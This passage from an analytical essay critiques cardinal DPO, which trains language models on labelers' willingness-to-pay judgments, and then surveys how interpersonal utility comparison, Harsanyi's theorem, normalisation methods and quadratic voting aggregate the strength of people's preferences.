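The pattern is consistent with cardinal DPO giving up some accuracy on small improvements to get more of the large ones right. But most of these figures are close to the 50% expected by chance, and both methods scored below 50% on substance. The researchers report no margins of error for the table. The two style figures equal six ninths and five ninths, so they may come from very few pairs.

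Whitfill and Slocum say that cardinal DPO won almost 55% more battles on Arena-Hard. On the test's 500 requests, that is about 29 wins instead of 19, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On tests of knowledge and reasoning, the two methods scored within half a point of each other.

The results also depend heavily on β, which sets the penalty for drifting.

| β | DPO, plain | Cardinal DPO, plain | DPO, WTP-weighted | Cardinal DPO, WTP-weighted |
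|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.0% | 65.0% | 47.2% | 75.6% |
| 0.1 | 51.1% | 51.6% | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| 0.25 | 34.0% | 34.0% | 22.8% | 28.2% |

Cardinal DPO never does worse than ordinary DPO here, and the researchers did not pick the most flattering setting for their main results. But raising β from 0.1 to 0.25 lowers plain accuracy by about 17 points for both methods, so something other than the kind of label is having a large effect on these runs. At 0.25, both methods rank the worse answer higher about two times in three.

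### Five labelers and one developer

The dollar amounts were hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum justify this by citing the meta-analysis by Murphy and colleagues as evidence that hypothetical amounts are not very different from real ones. But the same analysis suggests that people exaggerate large amounts more, which would distort the ratios this method is meant to measure. Some labelers' values weren't in dollars, because the researchers also tried setting the value of a reference improvement to 1 and asking for other values relative to it. The dataset includes both kinds of answers.

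It is also unclear what a labeler is pricing. Someone paid by the hour to read a stranger's question about a drug dose has no use for the answer, so she has to imagine what it would be worth to the person who asked, or to the developer. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether labelers' responses reflect real preferences before combining them. One check would be to ask the same labelers to price the same pairs a month later.

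Only one person priced each pair in the training data. On a small separate set, the labelers' judgments matched about 67% of the time. They also earned bonuses for matching each other, which gave them a reason to guess what the others would say.

Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation, so a labeler who answers $2, $4 and $6 ends up with the same values as one who answers $20, $40 and $60 for the same pairs. This removes differences in wealth and in how people use numbers, but it also removes any difference in how much they care. The theorem about units doesn't justify this step, because it allows one multiplier for all the scores, not a separate one for each labeler.

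Dividing each labeler's valuations by their spread can even hide the priorities the method is meant to reveal. If one labeler happened to get mostly health questions and another mostly film questions, a typical health correction would end up counting as much as a typical film correction. Assigning the pairs at random would largely prevent this.

The researchers say they are trying to satisfy the developer's preference, not to combine the preferences of many people. If so, the five labelers' answers are imperfect measurements of what the developer wants, and it makes sense to remove the differences between them. But the method then can't show whether a correction matters more to one user than to another.

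### Rival methods

No one appears to have independently replicated these experiments, although several later studies use parts of the approach. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 530 people from 52 countries to talk to four models without knowing which was which. Participants rated each conversation from 0 to 100 and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription, up to $10. The payments were hypothetical here too. The table compares three of the models with a generic one.

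| Model | Difference in rating | Difference in weekly WTP |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the participant's own past ratings | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Trained on everyone's past ratings | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Told about the participant in its instructions | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

A dollar of willingness to pay corresponds to between 13 and 16 rating points in every row, so on average the two measures show similar relative gaps between models. They agreed on a participant's favourite model 72.3% of the time, more often than any other pair of measures in the study. For comparing whole models, asking about money added little to asking for a rating. The study didn't train any model on the dollar amounts.

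Real payments are possible in some settings. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants were all given the same sum to bid for the use of an AI tool on a task that paid 50 cents for success, and they had to pay if they won. But such bids mainly measure how likely people think the tool is to help, since the prize is the same for everyone. *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026) used a similar procedure to price AI-written text, but advises treating the bids as hypothetical or only weakly tied to real payment.

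*Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues, 2024) avoided asking raters for numbers by having them compare answers to different prompts and say which answered its own prompt better. Pairs of raters agreed on 62% of these comparisons for summaries and 68.8% for dialogue, compared with 69% and 70.1% when both answers were to the same prompt. Models trained on these comparisons beat ordinary DPO by 5.2 and 3.3 percentage points. But the comparisons don't measure how much improving each answer would matter. A useless film review and a dangerous health answer may answer their prompts equally badly, even though improving the health answer matters more.

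Kaufmann and colleagues applied the idea of ordering gaps. When their method ordered comparisons by raters' own grades instead of by response time, it had very little order to learn from, because there were only two grades, slight and clear. It raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 points over standard training, which was not statistically significant.

Whitfill and Slocum suggest fixed budgets and lottery choices as next steps. *Mixture-of-Models* (2026) uses a budget of 100 points with square-root votes, but the voters are AI models choosing among answers to the same question, so their votes don't compare one prompt with another. *IncVNM* (2026), a recommender system, learns a user's utilities from choices between products with uncertain outcomes. Nobody seems to have used the same approach to decide what a chatbot should prioritise.

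*GOPO* (2026), by contrast, uses only the rank of each answer's reward, because comparisons give little reason to trust the reward's size. It modifies a common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. If one prompt has two answers with rewards of 0 and 100, and another has two with rewards of 0 and 0.2, GRPO rescales the rewards to −1 and +1 in both cases. A developer who paid for dollar judgments and then used GOPO or GRPO would lose the information that the gap between answers was much larger for the first prompt.

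## What each channel holds equal between people

By dividing each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation, Whitfill and Slocum chose what to hold equal between people before adding their intensities. Every channel that adds people up involves such a choice, called a normalisation. In effect, each channel adds up

*u*(*i*) / *s*(*i*),

where *u*(*i*) is person *i*'s gap and *s*(*i*) is the yardstick that the channel applies to that person. The table gives the yardstick for each channel and the result for the street.

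| Channel | Yardstick for each person | What the total assumes | Street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to pay | Worth of a dollar to them | A dollar is worth the same to everyone | opens, $300 to $100 |
| QV with money | Worth of a dollar to them | A dollar is worth the same to everyone | opens, 3 votes to 1 |
| QV with credits that keep their value | Worth of a credit to them | A credit is worth the same to everyone | stays closed, 10 to 6 |
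| QV with a fixed budget, no other issue | Combined size of all their gaps on the ballot | Everyone cares equally about the ballot as a whole | opens, 30 to 20 |
| One-person-one-vote ballot | Size of the gap itself | Everyone has the same amount at stake | opens, 3 to 2 |
| Five-point rating | Strength of feeling they call "strongly" | Labels mean the same to everyone, and the steps are equal | stays closed, 4 to 3 |
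| Pooled comparisons, consistent residents | Size of the gap itself | One label counts the same whoever gives it | opens, 60% to 40% |
| Pooled comparisons, noise scale of 2 | Noise scale (roughly) | Everyone is equally erratic | stays closed, 53% to 47% |

Three of the channels give the right answer, but only because the example makes their assumptions true or nearly true. Suppose Dee and Eve are reserved people who tick "somewhat oppose" for a loss of 5 units. The ratings then add up to +1, so the street opens, and the council could not detect the mistake from its records.

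Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, distinguish three things people can mean by a normalisation. Someone who gives everyone the same scale may believe that people's preferences are equally strong overall. Or they may think that some people's preferences are stronger, but that fairness requires treating everyone alike. Or they may think that there is no fact about whose preferences are stronger, but that people still need a common scale to reach an agreement.

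### Robbins and Harsanyi

The economist Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that comparisons of satisfaction between people have no scientific basis. Each person can observe only their own feelings, so no observation could settle whether Dee or Ana has more at stake. Robbins did not object to treating people as equals, but he wrote in 1938 that the assumption of equal capacity for satisfaction rests "upon ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration" (quoted in Karni and Weymark, 2024, *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*). On this view, a council that gives Dee and Ana the same scale has made a moral choice.

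Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replies that everyone makes such comparisons. Someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert will try to work out which friend would enjoy it most. He explains how this is possible with the formula

*U*(*i*) = *V*(*A*, *R*(*i*)),

where *A* is a person's circumstances and *R*(*i*) lists the traits that shape their tastes, which come from genes, education and experience. *V* stands for the laws of psychology, which are the same for everyone. If Ana and Dee react differently to a noisy street, the cause must lie in *R*, and Ana can try to imagine having Dee's traits.

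Harsanyi admits that we know little about *V* and often make mistakes, especially about people from other cultures, but a judgment can be mistaken and still be meaningful. He thinks the difficulty is serious only in unusual cases, which are much harder to judge than lost sleep. One such case is an obscure form of abstract art whose admirers may feel great enjoyment or may be deceiving themselves.

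Harsanyi's account describes well how people make these comparisons, but it does not refute Robbins. It assumes that two people with the same traits in the same circumstances would be equally satisfied. No observation can confirm that either, though most people would find it hard to doubt.

A common unit might help to compare the strength of people's preferences. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends such comparisons using the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive, an idea from the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth. If Dee's loss spans 50 such steps and Ana's gain spans 20, Dee has more at stake. Treating each step as equal between people gives more weight to those who notice finer differences in how they feel.

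### Harsanyi's weighted sum

In 1955 Harsanyi published a theorem that seems to derive the adding-up of utilities from premises that say nothing about adding. Karni and Weymark set out a version with three main premises:

- Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms behind the standard gamble.
- Society's preferences over lotteries satisfy them too.
- If nobody prefers lottery *q* to lottery *p*, society doesn't either, and if someone also prefers *p*, so does society.

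It follows that society must rank lotteries by

*w*(1)*u*(1) + *w*(2)*u*(2) + … + *w*(*n*)*u*(*n*),

where each *u* is a utility of the kind that the standard gamble measures and each weight *w* is positive. The third premise makes society's ranking depend only on the individual utilities. The first two make all the utilities, including society's, average out over the outcomes of a lottery, and a weighted sum (plus a constant, which changes nothing) is the only formula that does both.

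Each premise faces a standard objection. The objection to the first is that real people violate the axioms, as the Allais problem shows. A defender can reply that the theorem is about the preferences people would have if they were rational, but ballots and prices don't record those preferences.

The economist Peter Diamond attacked the second premise in 1967. Suppose the lorries must unload under either Dee's window or Eve's, and the council considers the two equally bad. The independence axiom then implies that tossing a coin is no better than picking Dee. Many people think the toss is better because it gives both women a chance of being spared. Defenders of the axiom reply that being picked without such a chance is part of what happens to Dee, so the council should have counted it when it described the outcomes.

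The third premise is less attractive when people disagree about the facts. Ana and Dee might both support a trial period, with the decision then based on a noise meter reading, because Ana is sure the reading will be low and Dee is sure it will be high. Their agreement depends on one of them being wrong. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite a result from the philosopher John Broome that when people disagree about probabilities, society's preferences can't both be coherent and always respect unanimity. Harsanyi's lotteries avoid this problem because their probabilities are known, but few public decisions have known probabilities.

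The conclusion also has critics. In a sum, Dee losing 10 units is no worse than Dee and Eve losing 5 each. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, argue that welfare analysis based on Harsanyi's approach may overlook such questions of distribution. Amartya Sen objected in 1976 that the *u*s describe choices between lotteries and need not measure wellbeing, and Weymark later showed this formally. Other numbers fit the same choices equally well, but society's ranking isn't a weighted sum of those numbers.

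The main difficulty in the street case is that the theorem does not determine the weights. The street stays closed under equal weights but opens if Ana, Ben and Cy get double weight. Both weightings satisfy every premise, so the council still has to choose a normalisation.

Harsanyi had another argument for equal weights. Someone who wants to be impartial should imagine having an equal chance of being each of the five residents, and would prefer whatever gives the highest average utility. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* quotes his claim that this follows without any further ethical assumption. But the person imagining this must compare being Ana with being Dee, and different people might compare them differently. Harsanyi assumed that they would all agree. *Fair Utilitarianism* reports that philosophers have disputed this assumption at length.

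### Equal ranges and equal spreads

A common way to fix the weights is range normalisation, which sets each person's worst option at 0 and best at 1 before adding the scores. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no voting rule based only on rankings meets a short list of reasonable conditions. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) derive range normalisation from weakened versions of those conditions. They mainly relax the requirement that society's ranking of two options depend only on how people rank those two, so that society can respond to how strongly people prefer one option to another. They have to relax it because the strength of a preference between two options can be measured only by comparing it with something else.

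Karni and Weymark reach the same rule by adding one premise to Harsanyi's. Society must be indifferent between two lotteries if two people have opposite preferences of equal strength on the 0-to-1 scale and everyone else is indifferent. This premise makes all the weights equal. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that using the 0-to-1 scale this way is a moral judgment. It treats people as if they all had the same capacity for wellbeing, even if they don't.

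Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer variance normalisation, which gives everyone's utilities the same variance. With two options, both methods make the gap between the options the same size for everyone, so the result is majority rule. With more options, the methods can give different results. Suppose the council is also deciding whether to build a playground, which would be worth 2 units each to Ana, Ben and Cy and nothing to Dee and Eve.

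| | Ana, Ben, Cy | Dee, Eve |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Playground only | +2 | 0 |
| Deliveries only | +2 | −5 |
| Both | +4 | −5 |
| Range | 4 | 5 |
| Standard deviation | 1.41 | 2.5 |
| Gap on deliveries ÷ range | 0.5 | 1 |
| Gap on deliveries ÷ standard deviation | 1.41 | 2 |

With equal ranges, the gains from deliveries add up to 1.5 and the losses to 2, so the street stays closed. With equal variances, the gains add up to 4.24 and the losses to 4, so it opens.

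In this example, QV with a fixed budget matches variance normalisation. Ana, Ben and Cy would split their credits equally between the two issues and cast 7.07 votes each on deliveries, while Dee and Eve would cast 10 each. The street would open by 21.2 votes to 20, the same ratio as 4.24 to 4. If the residents instead divided 100 points in proportion to importance, as Casella and Sanchez asked people to do, the street would stay closed by 200 points to 150, the same outcome as with equal ranges. Casella and Sanchez were therefore testing a voting system close to variance normalisation against a standard based on equal ranges.

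Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think that range normalisation gives too much influence to people like Dee, whose outcomes all fall at one of two levels. They make this point mainly about moral theories, where the same problem arises when someone is unsure which theory is true. In their example, Sophie could save her family from a murderer by lying. She is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1% confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. Range normalisation gives both theories the same range, so a lie is as bad under the strict theory as ten billion lives of agony are under utilitarianism. Her 1% confidence in the strict theory is then enough to require her to tell the truth.

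They also offer a more formal argument. A person who is indifferent between all the options has no influence on the total, so we can measure someone's "say" by how far their utilities are from complete indifference. The ordinary straight-line distance is

√((*u*(1) − *m*)² + (*u*(2) − *m*)² + …),

where the *u*s are one person's utilities for the different options and *m* is their average. This distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal say means equal variance. But if we measure distance by the largest single difference, equal say means equal range. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give a second argument, based on voting power, which favours variance if we count how much a person cares about each decision they swing. They describe their conclusion as tentative. It seems fair to say that "equal say" rules out some methods but doesn't single one out.

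Both methods also depend on the list of options. If the council adds an all-day truck route, a loss of 20 units for Dee, her range grows from 5 to 20 and her objection to night deliveries shrinks to a quarter of its former weight. A council could add such an option to reduce her influence. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore prefer to normalise over all the decisions that might arise, and show that normalising each decision separately can lead to choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. They accept that the broader method is hard to use, since they propose it as a standard of correctness, not a practical procedure. Someone has to choose a shorter list for a council that needs a practical procedure.

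### Whether stronger preferences should count for more

Suppose a sixth resident, Fay, gains or loses 100 units from everything the council does. Philosophers call such a person a utility monster. If the council adds up wellbeing, Fay gets her way on almost every issue. A ballot, a fixed budget and both kinds of normalisation prevent this. But they also limit a resident with severe asthma, for whom decisions about traffic, heating and parks matter a great deal. Her stakes are high because she is ill, and most people would want those stakes to count. A normalisation based only on preferences can't treat her differently from Fay.

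Expensive tastes raise a different doubt. Suppose Dee loses 5 units because she works early shifts, and Eve loses 5 because she has trained herself to enjoy nothing but midnight silence in her garden. Some people would say that Eve should bear part of her loss because she chose to develop the taste. If a council hands out money by adding up wellbeing, she may already do so, since someone who needs champagne to get the pleasure that others get from beer gains less from each dollar, and the money does more good elsewhere. In a yes-or-no decision, however, her whole loss counts. But few tastes are simply chosen, and a religious duty to pray in silence at midnight seems to deserve more respect than a hobby, though the council would record the same 5 units for either.

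People can also care intensely about how others live. Suppose Cy prays quietly at home, and ten neighbours would each gain 1 unit of wellbeing from a ban, while Cy would lose 8. If the council adds up wellbeing, the ban wins by 10 to 8. Cy does worse in a ballot that ignores intensity, where he loses by ten votes to one. If he would lose 12 units, counting intensity would save him, but a ballot still wouldn't. The better objection is to putting the ban to a vote at all. A right to pray at home protects Cy however strongly his neighbours feel, and the council doesn't have to judge which of their wishes are legitimate.

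Finally, some people have learned to want little. Suppose Dee has always lived beside busy roads and no longer hopes for quiet. She would pay little to stop the lorries and would tick "somewhat oppose". If she has lowered her hopes about everything, a fixed budget restores her influence, because dividing all her gaps by five doesn't change how she spends her credits. The same arithmetic limits Fay. If Dee has given up only on quiet, she will spend her credits on other issues and have less influence over the lorries. An ordinary ballot still gives her a full vote, as long as she would prefer the street closed.

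The economist Tyler Cowen has a broader worry about QV and similar schemes. In *My thoughts on quadratic voting and politics as education* (Marginal Revolution, 2015), he praises the idea but doubts that politics should simply take people's current preferences as given. If he is right, a debate that changed what Dee hopes for could help her more than a better measure of what she wants now.

### Buying votes when wealth is unequal

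In 2017, Ben Laurence and Itai Sher made the most detailed moral case against quadratic voting (QV), aimed at the version in which people buy votes with money. They argue that it records willingness to pay, which is not utility in any sense that philosophers have proposed. QV still picks the side with more at stake if rich and poor people have the same mix of views and intensities on an issue, but it may not if the two groups are on opposite sides.

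Suppose a plan would cost 40 rich residents 1 unit of wellbeing each and give 60 poor residents *g* units each, and a dollar is worth five times as much to the poor. The plan raises total wellbeing if 60*g* is more than 40, but it wins under quadratic voting only if 60*g*/5 is more than 40.

| Gain for each poor resident | Better choice | Majority rule | QV with money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.67 units | reject | adopts | rejects |
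| 0.67 to 3.33 units | adopt | adopts | rejects |
| More than 3.33 units | adopt | adopts | adopts |

Laurence and Sher conclude that neither system is always better for total wellbeing. They add that the losers can't rely on QV to get compensation. Suppose the street opens and the council then votes on whether the winners should pay the losers $120. Each side would pay up to $120 to win, so the vote is tied.

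One remedy is to charge people less for votes the more a dollar is worth to them, so that poorer people pay less. If a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as wealthy, one vote might cost everyone 1% of their wealth and two votes 4%. In Laurence and Sher's model, only rules of this kind always pick the side with more at stake. They still have reservations, because someone would have to decide how much a dollar matters at each level of wealth. That is partly a moral question, and they don't want a country's basic voting rules to depend on the answer.

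Their other objection would remain even if QV raised total wellbeing. They hold that on major public decisions, citizens should be consulted and have an equal opportunity to influence the result. If two countries go to war for equally good reasons, but only one consults its citizens first, the other's citizens have a complaint. QV meets this requirement only when everyone is equally wealthy, because then people who buy fewer votes could have bought more. In the extreme case of inequality, people too poor to buy any votes are in the same position as people who aren't allowed to vote.

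Laurence and Sher compare this to owning something jointly. If one owner says she cares about it more, the other can reply that they own it equally. They also point out that many votes are about values. Part of the dispute over abortion is whether it is murder, and a voter's answer is a judgment about right and wrong. How much she would pay to win, or how much happier winning would make her, doesn't affect whether that judgment is correct.

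Eric Posner and Glen Weyl replied to the criticism in their introduction to the same journal issue. They accept that willingness to pay gives the rich extra weight, but they expect the benefits of quadratic voting to matter more in practice. They argue that other reforms could compensate poorer people, and that charging for votes as a percentage of income or wealth would be little harder than running any other income-based tax. They add that society lets people gain from wealth because wealth creates jobs and tax revenue, and they see no reason not to allow the same in some local decisions, such as zoning.

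On equal standing, Posner and Weyl answer that formally equal rules can have very unequal results, and that the freedom to express a strong view is also a democratic value. They think quadratic voting might even reduce the influence of money by replacing lobbying and campaign donations. Laurence and Sher consider this unproven, and add that an advantage for the rich written into the voting rules is worse than an informal one because it signals that society doesn't care about giving everyone an equal say.

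Posner and Weyl acknowledge that their arguments for using money don't persuade most people, and they expect QV to spread first with artificial credits. Laurence and Sher call the version with credits promising. They think citizens who have equal budgets of credits and trade influence on one issue for influence on another are much like joint owners of several things, who can agree to divide them up without giving up their equal claims.
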